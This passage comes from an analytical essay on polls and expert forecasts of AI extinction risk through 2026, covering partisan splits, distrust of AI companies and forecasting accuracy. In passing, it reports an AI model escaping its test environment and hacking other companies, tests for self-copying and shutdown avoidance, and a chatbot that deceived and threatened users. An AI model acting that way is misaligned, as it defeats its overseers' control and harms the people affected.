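All the American polls since Coxon's resignation were taken within about a month of it, too soon to tell whether any rise in concern will last. If concern was between two and nine points above its April 2023 level and falls by half a point a month, as it did on average after 2023, it will return to that level between early 2027 and the spring of 2028. A new incident or another resignation could interrupt the decline, so a high reading in 2028 would be evidence of a lasting change of mind only if there had been few such events in the preceding months.

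## The view that politics and distrust of AI companies drove the rise

YouGov found that the share of American liberals concerned that AI would end humanity rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in September 2026, while the share among conservatives went from 45% to 44%. Both groups lived through the same advances in AI and could read about the same incidents, so if evidence alone had changed people's minds, concern should have risen in both.

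On this view, the rise had more to do with who makes AI and who supports it. Many people answer poll questions about extinction based on their general feeling about AI. That feeling got worse in 2025 and 2026, and liberals had an extra reason to dislike AI. The Greek Courier (2026), republishing an NBC News report, describes clearing the way for AI as a key priority of the Trump administration. A liberal who came to see AI as a project of billionaires and of a president they opposed would be readier to believe the worst about it, even without learning anything new about the danger. Expert estimates would stay flat because experts base them on technical arguments, which don't depend on who supports AI.

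### How much the split can show

The 19-point rise among liberals is too large to be chance, since it is more than twice the margin of error. That margin is about 8.5 points for the change among liberals and 8 for the change among conservatives. These estimates assume that the September poll had about 1,100 respondents, 30% of them liberal and 35% conservative, that the 2023 figures come from YouGov's November poll of 1,989 people, and that the weighting was like that of April 2026. Concern among conservatives could have risen by six or seven points without producing a detectable change in the polls.

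YouGov interviewed different people each time, so some of the rise in concern among liberals could come from changes in who calls themselves liberal. For this to explain the whole rise, about a fifth of liberals, all unconcerned, would have had to drop the label and be replaced by concerned people who adopted it. That much switching in three years is hard to believe.

YouGov's summary compares only liberals and conservatives, so it doesn't show how much moderates' concern changed. If moderates barely moved, the rise could be explained by whatever made liberals so worried. If they moved almost as much as liberals, most of the country became more worried, and the question is why conservatives did not. The closest evidence suggests that moderates did move. In YouGov's late September poll, independents were closer to Democrats than to Republicans in how often they called AI's risks very serious.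 However, independents and moderates are different groups, and that question covers all of AI's risks.

The change from a Democratic president in 2023 to a Republican one in 2026 does not by itself explain the rise. People tend to be gloomier about the country when the other party holds the presidency, so conservatives should have become less concerned as liberals became more concerned, but conservatives' concern hardly changed.

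### When the two sides diverged

YouGov's summary reports the ideological split for only two dates. Other polls help to show when the split began, although their questions differ and most compare parties rather than ideological groups.

| Date | What respondents said | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | AI could someday threaten the existence of the human race | 75% | 78% | −3 |
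| June 2025 | More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 51% | 50% | +1 |
| February to March 2026 | Concerned that a technology will end the human race | 46% | 37% | +9 |
| March to April 2026 | Concerned that AI will end the human race | 52% | 48% | +4 |
| March to April 2026 | AI's effects on society will be negative | 51% | 41% | +10 |
| September 2026 | AI's risks are very serious | 53% | 29% | +24 |

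The first row comes from WIOD's report of a YouGov poll. The second comes from a Pew survey described in *Both Republicans and Democrats are more concerned than excited about AI* (2026), a blog's May 2026 repost of Pew's analysis. Given that date, the survey is almost certainly Pew's from June 2025. Republicans had been the more concerned party in Pew's surveys since 2021, so the parties were level only because Democrats had caught up. Pew counts independents who lean towards a party as members of it, so nearly everyone is in one of the two groups. Since the national figure barely changed between 2023 and 2025, Republicans probably became less concerned while Democrats became more so. People seem to have begun sorting themselves by party well before the warnings of 2026.

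The political split was still hard to detect in October 2025, when, according to the longer write-up by Travis M., the website Clearer Thinking asked people in the United States about 16 worries concerning AI. Political alignment had no statistically significant effect on their overall level of concern, though conservatives were slightly less worried about inequality and discrimination. Together, the demographic factors in the study explained only 8% of the variation in concern.

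By early 2026, Democrats were more worried than Republicans on at least one question. YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect* reports a nine-point gap over whether a technology will end the human race, which is probably larger than sampling error given the 2,177 respondents. A month later, when YouGov (2026) asked about AI alone, the gap was four points, well within the margin of error of about ten. Most of that gap arose because more Republicans were unsure (17%, compared with 12% of Democrats). Among people with an opinion, 59% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans were concerned. Independents were the least concerned, at 38%, or 49% of those with an opinion.

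AI was not yet a typical party issue. In the March 2026 NBC News poll, 20% of voters said Republicans were better at handling AI and 19% said Democrats were. Another 33% said neither party was good at it, and 24% said the parties were about the same. Both parties scored lower on AI than either did on any other issue in the poll.

The party figures therefore suggest that much of the split over extinction opened after April 2026. They don't prove it, because only some Democrats are liberals. If half of Democrats were liberal and 61% of those liberals were already concerned in April, 43% of the other half would have to be concerned to give the party's total of 52%, which is quite possible.

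The timing limits how much politics can explain. National concern recovered from 36% in late 2024 to 45% in April 2026. If Republicans had no part in that recovery, about 48% of them must already have been concerned in late 2024, compared with around 30% of everyone else. It is much more likely that both parties became more worried during 2025. A shift among liberals better explains what happened after April 2026 than the recovery before it.

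### Whether people came to dislike AI in general

The view also requires that people turned against AI as a whole. YouGov's polls support this for late 2024 to mid-2025, when the share of Americans expecting AI to have negative effects on society rose alongside concern about extinction.

| Date | Expect negative effects on society | Concerned about extinction |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 34% | 36% |
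| March 2025 | 40% | 37% |
| June 2025 | 47% | 43% |
| April 2026 | 46% | 45% |

General pessimism about AI rose earlier and by more than concern about extinction, as expected if people's feelings about AI shape their answers about extinction. But the order depends on a one-point change in concern between the first two polls, and a sampling error of a few points could reverse it.

Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) gives better support because it reaches back to 2023. In Gallup's surveys with Bentley University, the share of Americans who thought AI did more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026. Concern about extinction moved similarly, falling from 46% to 36% and then rising to 45%. The two may have reached their low points at different times, because concern about extinction was already rising again by June 2025, but a general mood that improved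 and then worsened would explain both trends.

Pew's measure of general unease about AI stayed between 50% and 52% in every survey from 2023 to 2026, according to *Young adults in the US are increasingly wary of AI* (Pew Research Center, 2026), even while concern about extinction dipped and recovered.

Young adults are the clearest counterexample to the idea that dislike of AI produces fear of extinction. Gallup found that the share of 18- to 29-year-olds who thought AI did more harm than good rose from 30% in 2023 to 47% in 2026. But in YouGov's polls, the share of under-30s who were concerned about extinction fell from 60% in April 2023 to 43% in April 2026. Among people aged 65 or over, it rose from 30% to 44%, and the age gap disappeared.

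Both changes are larger than sampling error would normally produce, although the 2023 poll asked about other causes of extinction first and 22% of under-30s were not sure in 2026. The changes also make it unlikely that age explains the split between liberals and conservatives. Liberals tend to be younger, but young people as a group had not become more concerned by April.

### Trust in the companies

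In September 2026 the Quinnipiac University Poll found that 45% of Americans had no trust at all in the leaders of AI companies, another 29% did not trust them much, and only 3% trusted them a lot. Distrust this widespread could make people more likely to believe that the companies are building something dangerous, but a single poll can't show that distrust grew.

Gallup has asked Americans every year how much they trust businesses to use AI responsibly. The share with at least some trust fell from 31% in 2025 to 27% in 2026, but it was still higher than in 2023 or 2024. If distrust drove fear of extinction, Americans should have been less afraid in 2026 than in 2023. Instead, they were about as concerned in April 2026 as in 2023, and probably more concerned by September. However, Gallup's question covers every business that uses AI, and someone can trust their bank to use AI responsibly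 without trusting AI companies such as OpenAI.

The political breakdown also fits poorly with this part of the view. Republicans were the most trusting political group, and their trust fell the most, from 41% to 35% in a year. But conservatives showed no increase in concern about extinction.

People can also object to the companies' power without thinking that AI will kill everyone. In April 2026, 46% of Americans told YouGov they were very concerned about AI concentrating power in technology companies, while 18% were very concerned about extinction. Dislike of the industry was common enough that it could have contributed to fear of extinction, but most people who were very concerned about the companies' power were not very concerned about extinction.

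### Fear of losing work

Worry about jobs, the most obvious source of a general grudge against AI, did not rise along with concern about extinction. In YouGov's polls, the share of workers who feared for their own jobs stayed at about 35% from 2023 to 2026. If workers with that fear had become more afraid of AI in every respect, worry about jobs should have risen too.

Workers' expectations of job losses in their own industries changed more, but they didn't rise and fall with concern about extinction. In August 2024, 48% of employed Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs in their industry. The share fell to 31% in June 2025, when concern about extinction was recovering, then rose to 41% by April 2026, when concern was only two points higher than in June 2025.

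Fear for other people's jobs did grow. The share of adults who expected AI to reduce job opportunities rose from 56% in April 2025 to 70% in March 2026, according to the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026). In Gallup's surveys, the share expecting fewer US jobs within ten years rose from 73% to 79% between 2025 and 2026. People seem to have become more pessimistic about AI's effect on the country than about its effect on them.

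That kind of pessimism could have contributed to the political split. In April 2026, YouGov found that 59% of Democrats and 42% of Republicans were very concerned about AI replacing human jobs, a much wider gap than the one over extinction. But including those who were "somewhat concerned" brings the figures to 81% and 79%, so the parties differed in how strongly they worried about job losses.

### Britain as a check

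Britain is a useful comparison because its parties have lined up differently on AI. The centre-left Labour government elected in 2024 has promoted AI as a source of economic growth, so left-leaning Britons have less partisan reason to oppose it. If dislike of AI depended on American party politics, Britons should be noticeably warmer towards it than Americans are.

King's College London surveyed 2,000 people aged 16 and over in April 2026 for *AI and the Future of Work* (2026). Of those surveyed, 41% were afraid of AI and only 24% thought it positive for humanity. As in the United States, people worried more about the economy than about themselves: 69% worried about the economic impact of job losses, while 38% of workers worried that AI would replace their own job.

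About 65% of Britons also thought AI's economic benefits would go mainly to wealthy investors and large companies, while 7% thought society would share them fairly. King's College London compared its results with a January Ipsos poll of Americans and found that 52% of Britons, but only 36% of Americans, thought AI would make corporate decisions less transparent and accountable. Suspicion of business is possible without an alliance between AI companies and the Trump administration.

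But believing that the rich will take the gains from AI does not always make people dislike it. Among British university students, 57% expected the benefits to go mainly to investors and large companies, not far below the public's 65%. Yet 43% of the students thought AI was positive for humanity, nearly twice the public's share. Students use and understand AI differently from the average adult, so this comparison doesn't rule out an effect of distrust.

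The King's College London survey is the first of a new series, so it cannot show whether British opinion has changed. Better evidence of change is that the share of Britons naming AI as a likely cause of extinction rose ten points in 2023, before Trump returned to office. YouGov also reported growing worry in Britain about AI's impact in September 2026, after a week of warnings. If concern about extinction rose then among both Labour and Conservative voters, American party politics would be a poor general explanation. A rise only among voters on the left would suggest that hostility to Trump and the American AI companies had spread to Britain.

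### Why evidence could still have played a part

The evidence could still have had an effect despite a political split, because opponents can see the same event and trust different people to explain it. In the earlier example, a researcher's warning raised someone's estimate from 2% to about 9%. A person who thinks the researcher would have issued the warning anyway, perhaps to win support for regulation, would stay at 2%. Both would be reasoning correctly from their beliefs about the researcher.

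The flat line among conservatives could also be the sum of two changes. Suppose that events raised concern by $e$ points in both groups, while politics raised it by $p$ points among liberals and lowered it by $p$ among conservatives. Then

$$e + p = 19 \quad\text{and}\quad e - p = -1,$$

which gives $e = 9$ and $p = 10$. On those assumptions, evidence moved conservatives nearly as much as politics did, but in the opposite direction. Nothing in the polls shows that the political effect was equal on the two sides, and other values would fit if it was not. The example shows only that the same figures are compatible with a large effect of evidence.

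Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) provides some direct support for the role of trust. In its tests, warnings from Musk, Altman and Amodei persuaded liberals more than conservatives, while an account of a real incident persuaded both. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that liberals became afraid because they distrusted the industry, since they gave its leaders' warnings more weight. But liberals may have distrusted these men in general and still found them credible when they warned about their own products.

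An experiment could separate the two explanations better than more national polls. Researchers could show randomly chosen groups the same account of an AI system escaping its test environment, attributed to a Republican senator, a Democratic senator or nobody, and then ask them to estimate the chance of extinction. Other groups would see only a statement about which party supports the AI industry before giving their estimates. If conservatives raised their estimates when a Republican reported the incident, they would be responding to evidence once they trusted the source. If the statement about party support alone changed people's estimates, they would be responding to politics without any evidence about the danger.

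Repeated interviews with the same people would help to show what happened outside an experiment. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI W38 Topline* (2026) reports results by party from such a panel, in which 1,241 US adults answered in both February to March and June to July 2026. Both rounds came before the September warnings. A later round that also included questions about extinction and trust in AI companies could show whether the people who became afraid had already turned against the industry or did so only afterwards.

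## The view that experts had no reason to move

Warnings, news and party politics may have changed the public's mind about AI without giving experts any reason to change theirs. Someone who already expected powerful AI and had allowed for its dangers learns little about those dangers from seeing it arrive. On this view, good forecasters' estimates of the risk of catastrophe should stay flat in years when AI improves about as fast as they expected.

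The philosopher Joe Carlsmith set out the reasoning in May 2023, soon after OpenAI released GPT-4. He had noticed that each new model worried people who hadn't worried about AI before. That made sense if the improvement surprised them. But people who can already predict that future models will be much better should, on average, be as worried today as they will be when those models arrive.

### What the arrival of powerful AI would teach

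Suppose all of the danger comes from powerful AI. Let $p$ be someone's estimate of the chance that it arrives, and $r$ their estimate of the chance of disaster if it does. Their overall estimate of the chance of disaster is $p \times r$. When the AI arrives, $p$ becomes 1 and the overall estimate rises to $r$.

Suppose two people both put $r$ at 5%, and both then become certain that powerful AI will arrive. The first had given it a 90% chance, so their estimate of catastrophe rises from 4.5% to 5%. The second had given it a 20% chance, so theirs rises from 1% to 5%. They now agree, but only the second, who was surprised, has become much more worried. If experts were mostly like the first person and the public like the second, the same news would raise concern in the polls and leave expert estimates almost unchanged.

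Many forecasters did expect powerful AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* covers a project that brought together 11 sceptics, mostly superforecasters, and 11 worried experts in April and May 2023. The median sceptic and the median worried expert gave 90% and 88% chances that AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive fields by 2100. Yet the groups' final median estimates of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 were 0.12% and 20%. If all of that risk comes from such AI, its arrival would raise the two estimates only to about 0.13% and 23%.

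The participants spent eight weeks looking for the questions whose answers would most change their minds, most of them due to be answered by 2030. Progress in many AI capabilities mattered little to their views. One of the best questions was whether METR, a group that tests AI models, or a similar group would find that AI had dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The participants estimated that answering it would close only about 5% of the gap between the two sides. The study included only 22 people, chosen because they disagreed, so its results can't be generalized to AI researchers as a whole. They do show that informed people can expect a great deal of progress without expecting it to change their view of the risk.

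Theoretical arguments generally did not move the sceptics, but they said that real demonstrations of dangerous abilities would. The OpenAI model that escaped its test environment and hacked other companies in 2026 came close to such a demonstration, although it is not known to have copied itself. The latest published expert estimates are from June 2026, before news of the escape became widespread. The view that experts had no reason to move may therefore explain why estimates were flat until then, but it is no reason to expect them to stay flat.

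The Forecasting Research Institute found that both experts and superforecasters in the XPT had underestimated the AI progress of these years. Experts can also expect AGI this century without expecting it soon. In LEAP's spring 2026 survey, according to the Institute, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and a median date of 2050 if that happened. Together, those answers imply only about a 40% chance by 2050, so AGI in 2030 would be new information for the typical expert.

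Carlsmith allows for this. Someone who thinks AGI is likely but not certain by some date can expect to become more worried when it arrives, and then less worried if nothing goes wrong. But the chance they give to their estimate later being $k$ times as high should be no more than $1/k$. If someone at 1% gave a 20% chance to being at 10% one day, those futures alone would bring their average future estimate to 2%, so they should already be at 2% or higher.

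The evidence is mixed on whether the public was more surprised than experts. LEAP asked its panel to place AI's impact by 2040 on a scale where 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. In summer 2025 the public's average was 7.18 and the experts' was 7.86, so the public had more room for surprise. But by spring 2026 the experts' average had risen by 0.20 and the public's by only 0.07. Surprise at AI's progress doesn't seem to have changed the public's expectations much before the summer of 2026.

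### Questions that take powerful AI for granted

Experts can also change their minds about AI without changing their answers to a particular question. In its question about long-run effects, AI Impacts asks respondents to assume that machines will outperform people at every task, so the answer is $r$, the risk once such machines exist. A researcher who becomes more confident that these machines are coming, or expects them sooner, need not change that answer.

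Other questions leave room for the chance that powerful AI never arrives or arrives too late to matter:

| Question | Assumes powerful AI? | Deadline | Would expecting AI sooner raise the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, long-run effects | Yes | None | Only if sooner means more dangerous |
| Metaculus, extinction after AGI | Yes | Five years after AGI | Only if sooner means more dangerous |
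| LEAP, catastrophe if progress is rapid | Yes | 2100 | Hardly, because the pace is given |
| AI Impacts, extinction or disempowerment | No | None | Only if AI also seems likelier ever to arrive, or more dangerous |
| AI Impacts, the same within 100 years | No | 100 years | Yes |
| XPT, catastrophe from AI | No | 2100 | Yes |
| Metaculus, extinction from any cause | No | 2100 | Yes |

Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the year by which researchers gave such machines a 50% chance of existing moved 13 years earlier, to 2047. Grace and colleagues report that it had moved by only one year between 2016 and 2022. The equivalent date for the automation of every occupation moved from 2164 to 2116. Researchers also expected 21 of 32 narrower milestones, such as folding laundry, sooner than before, and the other 11 later.

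The 13-year shift is unlikely to come from the question wording or from the wider range of researchers invited in 2023. Half of the researchers gave a probability for each of several dates, and they forecast a 50% chance of such machines within 34 years. The other half gave a date for each of several probabilities, and they forecast the same chance within 17 years. Both forecasts are sooner than the combined 2022 forecast of 37 years. Participants from the two conferences sampled in 2022 also gave answers much like everyone else's. The exact dates are less reliable than the shift, because researchers put the automation of all occupations almost 70 years after the automation of all tasks, although the two are nearly the same thing.

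So researchers did update on something, but the question about long-run effects was poorly suited to detecting it. The version of the extinction question with a 100-year limit was better suited, but even its answers would barely change with a further shift to earlier dates. In 2023 its mean was 14.4%, compared with 16.2% for the version without a limit, so researchers evidently thought that most of the danger would come within a century anyway. A question with a 2050 deadline would be much more sensitive to such a shift.

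Question design can't explain every estimate that stayed flat. Metaculus' question about extinction by 2100 doesn't assume AGI, and its median stayed at 1% to 2% while the site's users moved their expected date for AGI eight years earlier. They may already have been confident that AGI would arrive well before 2100, in which case the eight-year shift would make little difference to their extinction estimates.

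Answers to several other AI Impacts questions fit the view better. Grace and colleagues asked researchers what would happen once machines could do every task. The median answers were the same in 2016, 2022 and 2023, even though the expected dates for such machines moved. The median chance of explosive technological progress was 20% within two years of that point and 80% within 30 years. The median chance that AI would be vastly better than humans within two years was 10%.

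But researchers' answers to questions that assume powerful AI exists can change too. The median chance they gave to "extremely good" long-run effects fell from 20% to 10% between 2016 and 2022, while the date they expected it to arrive barely changed. Their beliefs about when powerful AI will arrive seem largely separate from their beliefs about what it will do.

That separation is odd if a faster arrival is more dangerous. LEAP's experts think it is, and put the risk five times as high if progress is rapid. If the researchers AI Impacts surveyed agreed, expecting powerful AI 13 years sooner should have raised their estimates of extremely bad outcomes, even though those estimates already assumed it would arrive. Instead, the mean fell from 14% to 9%. Either they didn't think speed mattered much, or something else made them more hopeful.

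### How much faster progress should add

LEAP's medians for a catastrophe by 2100, 2% if progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid, give a rough idea of how much an expert's overall estimate should move. Weighted as before, with a 20% chance of rapid progress, they give an overall estimate of

$$0.20 \times 10\% + 0.80 \times 2\% = 3.6\%.$$

Doubling the chance of rapid progress to 40% raises the estimate by 1.6 percentage points to 5.2%, an increase of a little under half. To double the estimate, the expert would have to put the chance of rapid progress at 65%. A large change in the expert's view of AI progress therefore changes the estimated risk fairly little.

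The effect depends on the deadline:

| Catastrophe by | If slow | If rapid | Overall, with a 20% chance of rapid progress | Overall, with a 40% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 0.26% | 0.45% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% | 1.8% | 2.6% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% | 3.6% | 5.2% |

The estimate for 2030 rises by about 70%, but that is less than 0.2 percentage points. A survey that reported whole numbers would not show the increase.

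This arithmetic leaves out LEAP's moderate scenario, which probably carries a risk between those of the other two. If that risk were 5%, moving 20 points of probability from moderate to rapid progress would add only one percentage point to the total. The calculation also treats a group's medians as one person's beliefs. The expert who gave the middle answer for slow progress may not be the one who gave it for rapid progress, and the median of everyone's overall estimates could differ from 3.6%.

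The 20% starting point is only an illustration, because LEAP has no good figure for what experts believe. Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025) said that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress by 2030. But LEAP had asked what percentage of panelists would say in 2030 that progress had been rapid. An expert who was certain that progress would be moderate might still answer 23% if they expected 23% of their colleagues to call it rapid. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, a forum post, argues that the number is therefore unsuitable as evidence of what experts believe about AI progress. The institute has since corrected the wording in its report.

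Even with these simplifications, the arithmetic weakens the claim that experts had no reason at all to move. Experts who came to think rapid progress was more likely had some reason to raise their estimates, but the justified increase was too small for surveys this imprecise to detect reliably.

### Good news and bad news together

Experts may also have learned a great deal without changing their estimates, if the evidence pointed in both directions. Suppose an expert puts the chance of catastrophe at 5%, or odds of 5 to 95. Faster progress doubles the odds to 10 to 95, or about 9.5%. Then new models turn out to be easier to control than the expert had feared, which halves the odds and returns the estimate to 5%. Surveys taken before and after would find no change, just as they would if the expert had ignored the news.

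Forecasters have given reasons for the risk to rise and to fall. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that optimists and pessimists on the LEAP panel agreed that faster progress raises the risk, because policymakers and society have less time to adapt. Some of them also expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules, which would lower the risk and limit how much a frightening incident should raise a forecast. A blackout caused by an AI system, for example, is evidence that AI can do harm, but it may also make a much larger disaster less likely by prompting such rules.

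Carlsmith saw both bad and good news in early 2023. Microsoft's chief executive declared that a race had begun, and an early version of the company's Bing chatbot deceived and threatened users. But public sympathy for concerns about AI had surprised and slightly encouraged some of the most pessimistic people.

An old worry about AI, as the computer scientist Stuart Russell described it, is that "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". In 2023, 54% of the researchers AI Impacts asked still called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, and Grace and colleagues found the same pattern in 2022. People often suggest that models that follow instructions are good news too, and chatbots could have made the worry seem less serious because they usually grasp what a user means. But if ChatGPT reassured researchers about extinction, it doesn't seem to have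 done so by settling this worry.

The idea that these reasons cancelled out is an inference. LEAP's panelists explained why they thought the risk was high or low, not why their estimates had or hadn't changed since an earlier survey. Neither the LEAP summary nor the AI Impacts results describe anyone raising an estimate because of faster progress and then lowering it because models behaved well.

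Researchers' answers were about as spread out in 2023 as in 2022, whereas the spread should have grown if many had reacted strongly but in opposite directions. The middle half of the answers spanned 19 percentage points in both years for extinction or disempowerment from AI advances, and 29 points in both years for the version about losing control of AI. However, the 2022 samples were small, and good and bad news could have cancelled out within each person's own estimate, which would leave the spread unchanged.

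LEAP participants moved in opposite directions on a different question, AI's impact by 2040. In the nine months between the two surveys, 15% raised their forecast by more than one level on the scale and 11% lowered it by more than one level. Most of that movement was not visible in the average. However, the question was about how important AI would be, and someone can expect AI to be as important as electricity without expecting it to kill anyone.

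### Round numbers and published medians

The median may also be stable because experts repeat their answers out of habit. Most people can't tell a 5% chance of extinction from a 6% chance, so they pick a familiar number and would probably pick it again after a modest change of mind. In the LEAP example, anyone who rounds to the nearest multiple of five would report both 3.6% and 5.2% as 5%.

The AI Impacts data show clear signs of rounding. Every median for extinction or disempowerment was exactly 5% or 10%. The quartiles also seem to fall on convenient numbers. An interquartile range of 19 points most likely runs from 1% to 20%, and one of 29 points from 1% to 30%. For the question with a 100-year limit, the range was 19.9 points, which probably means 0.1% to 20%.

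Rounding makes a median hard to move. On the 2023 question about long-run effects, 58% of researchers gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance and 38% gave them at least 10%. The median therefore fell among the 20% who answered between 5% and just under 10%. It would have risen to 10% only if about 12% of all the researchers had raised their answers from below 10% to 10% or more. It would have fallen below 5% only if about 8% had lowered their answers to below 5% or been replaced by people who answered below 5%.

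Some critics suspect that people who say 5% really mean a tiny fraction of 1%. AI Impacts replies that someone with such a low estimate who felt obliged to give a whole number would choose 0% or 1%. This is a good defence of 5% as a rough level, but it doesn't show that people would change their answer if their opinion changed.

Rounding can't be the whole explanation, because the median for extremely good outcomes fell from 20% to 10% despite rounding. Rounding mainly hides small changes of opinion, and the LEAP arithmetic suggests that faster progress should have produced small changes.

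A published median could also anchor later answers, since a researcher who has read that the typical expert says 5% may treat that as the respectable answer. The 2023 invitation linked to earlier surveys, but AI Impacts notes that the abstract of the 2016 paper doesn't mention extinction and that the page about the 2022 survey mentions it only further down. Researchers who had given little or no thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines also had a median of 5%, and they were the least likely to know the earlier result. Anchoring was therefore probably not the main reason for the match between 2022 and 2023. That group's median also suggests that 5% may be a natural answer for a risk that seems small but worth taking seriously.

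Anchoring could matter more in later surveys, since the 5% figure has become much better known. Experts also pay attention to one another. In its 2023 project with sceptics and worried experts, the Forecasting Research Institute found that one of the most informative questions for both groups was whether their peers would change their risk estimates. If many experts wait for their colleagues to move first, the median could stay the same even after the evidence has given them reason to change their estimates.

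## The view that experts were slow to update, or that medians hide their movement

Experts may have had good reason to raise their estimates after 2023 and failed to do so, or they may have raised them in ways the published medians don't show. On this view, AI progress outran what most experts and forecasters had predicted. People who are repeatedly surprised in the same direction should revise the beliefs behind their forecasts, including any beliefs about risk that rest on the same assumptions.

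The argument is strongest for a forecaster who got a big surprise. Suppose someone gives a 10% chance to a world of rapid AI progress and 90% to a world of slow progress. AI has a 20% chance of reaching some milestone by 2025 in the rapid world and a 0.5% chance in the slow one, so the forecaster's overall estimate for the milestone is

$$0.10 \times 20\% + 0.90 \times 0.5\% = 2.45\%.$$

Once AI reaches it, the chance that progress is rapid rises, by Bayes' rule, to 2/2.45, or about 82%. If the forecaster also accepts the LEAP experts' median estimates of the risk of a catastrophe by 2100 (2% if progress is slow, 10% if it is rapid), the forecaster's own estimate should triple, from 2.8% to 8.5%.

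### What forecasters missed

The superforecasters in the XPT had a surprise of about that size. In 2022 they gave a 2.3% chance that AI would by now have performed at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. AI systems did so in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability that each group had assigned to what actually happened on four measures of AI progress:

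| Measure | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters were further off on every measure. A single wrong belief about the pace of AI could have caused all four errors, so they probably aren't independent.

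The forecasters did not underestimate technology in general. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. An analysis published by Open Philanthropy found a similar pattern in older Metaculus forecasts about AI, which were too low for benchmark scores but too high for computing power and the number of publications.

AI continued to advance faster than forecast in 2026. METR measures the length of the software tasks that a model can complete with 80% success, based on how long a human expert would need. In a survey that ran from 20 April to 11 May, the Forecasting Research Institute asked LEAP's panel how high this figure would be by the end of the year. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median expert predicted 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported 3.1 hours for a preview of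 Anthropic's Mythos model.

Experts seem to have underestimated progress in mathematics even more. In LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), the median expert gave a 20% chance that by 2030 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. About a year later, OpenAI announced its solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reports that in November of that year an Anthropic mathematician working with the company's Claude model proved another, the Riemann hypothesis.

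However, the question counted a problem as solved only once the Clay Mathematics Institute accepted the solution, which takes at least two years from publication. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland explains that this rule led him to give only 2% for 2027, though he gave 40% for 2030. Some of the experts' pessimism was therefore due to this delay. But many panelists with low forecasts also doubted, wrongly, that current AI methods could produce the conceptual breakthroughs these problems need.

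### Forecasters who kept up

Some forecasters anticipated AI progress fairly well. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* covers 421 people who made forecasts for the end of 2025, most of them recruited through posts and a newsletter from the website AI Digest. They expected AI's score on a set of very hard mathematics problems to rise from 2% to 40%, and it reached 40.7%. Their forecasts were also close on three of the other four benchmarks, but were 20 points too low on the fifth, a test of hacking skills.

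These forecasters were also unusually worried. Three-quarters of them gave more than a 10% chance that machines able to do every human task would lead to extremely bad outcomes such as extinction. Only 38% of the AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a similar outcome at least a 10% chance. This is weak evidence that seeing AI progress clearly makes people fear it, because predicting one year ahead in 2025 was much easier than predicting three years ahead in 2022, and followers of an AI forecasting newsletter may have been worried before they made any forecasts. Within the group, people who expected such machines by 2030 were no more accurate than those who expected them later.

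The experts overestimated how many Americans would name computers or technology as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025. Their median forecast was 2%, and the result was about 0.6%.

The superforecasters who had been so wrong in 2022 also seem to have changed their minds. In the XPT, they gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists, while the experts gave 9%. By spring 2026, LEAP's superforecasters expected slightly faster progress than its experts did. Their median date for AGI, assuming it arrives this century, was 2047, three years before the experts'. They expected AI to manage eight-hour software tasks by 2028, while the experts said 2030.

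The XPT and LEAP superforecasters are not all the same people, but LEAP also collected forecasts from the same people nine months apart. On its scale of AI's impact by 2040, the superforecasters' average rose by 0.39 of a level, nearly twice the experts' 0.20. The group that had made the larger error therefore moved further, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that forecasters ignore their mistakes. This evidence covers only AI's progress and importance, and nobody has published a similar comparison for the risk of catastrophe.

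### Whether accurate forecasters saw more risk

If underestimating AI leads people to underestimate its danger, the most accurate forecasters in the XPT should have given higher risk estimates. The Forecasting Research Institute checked this using the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025 and found correlations close to zero, none statistically significant, between participants' accuracy and their estimates of long-term risks.

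This result removes one of the view's most attractive arguments, because the XPT gives no grounds for saying that either the more worried or the less worried forecasters were more accurate.

The test was weak, however. The 38 questions covered climate technology and nuclear weapons as well as AI, and someone who predicts hydrogen prices accurately may not predict AI accurately. Participants also differed little in accuracy, with only 0.18 standard deviations between the best and worst groups, and individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule that nothing would change. A link between accuracy and beliefs about risk would be hard to find in such data even if it existed.

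On the AI questions alone, the experts did better than the superforecasters. On each of the four measures, they gave the actual result two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. The experts had also given a much higher chance of extinction from AI, but someone who gives high probabilities to everything about AI would look accurate whenever AI advances quickly, and could still be wrong about extinction.

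Comparing forecasters also can't show how any one of them should have reacted to AI progress. A forecaster whose low estimate of the risk depended on slow progress had a reason to raise it after 2022, whether or not accurate forecasters were more worried on average.

### Two ways of seeing AI

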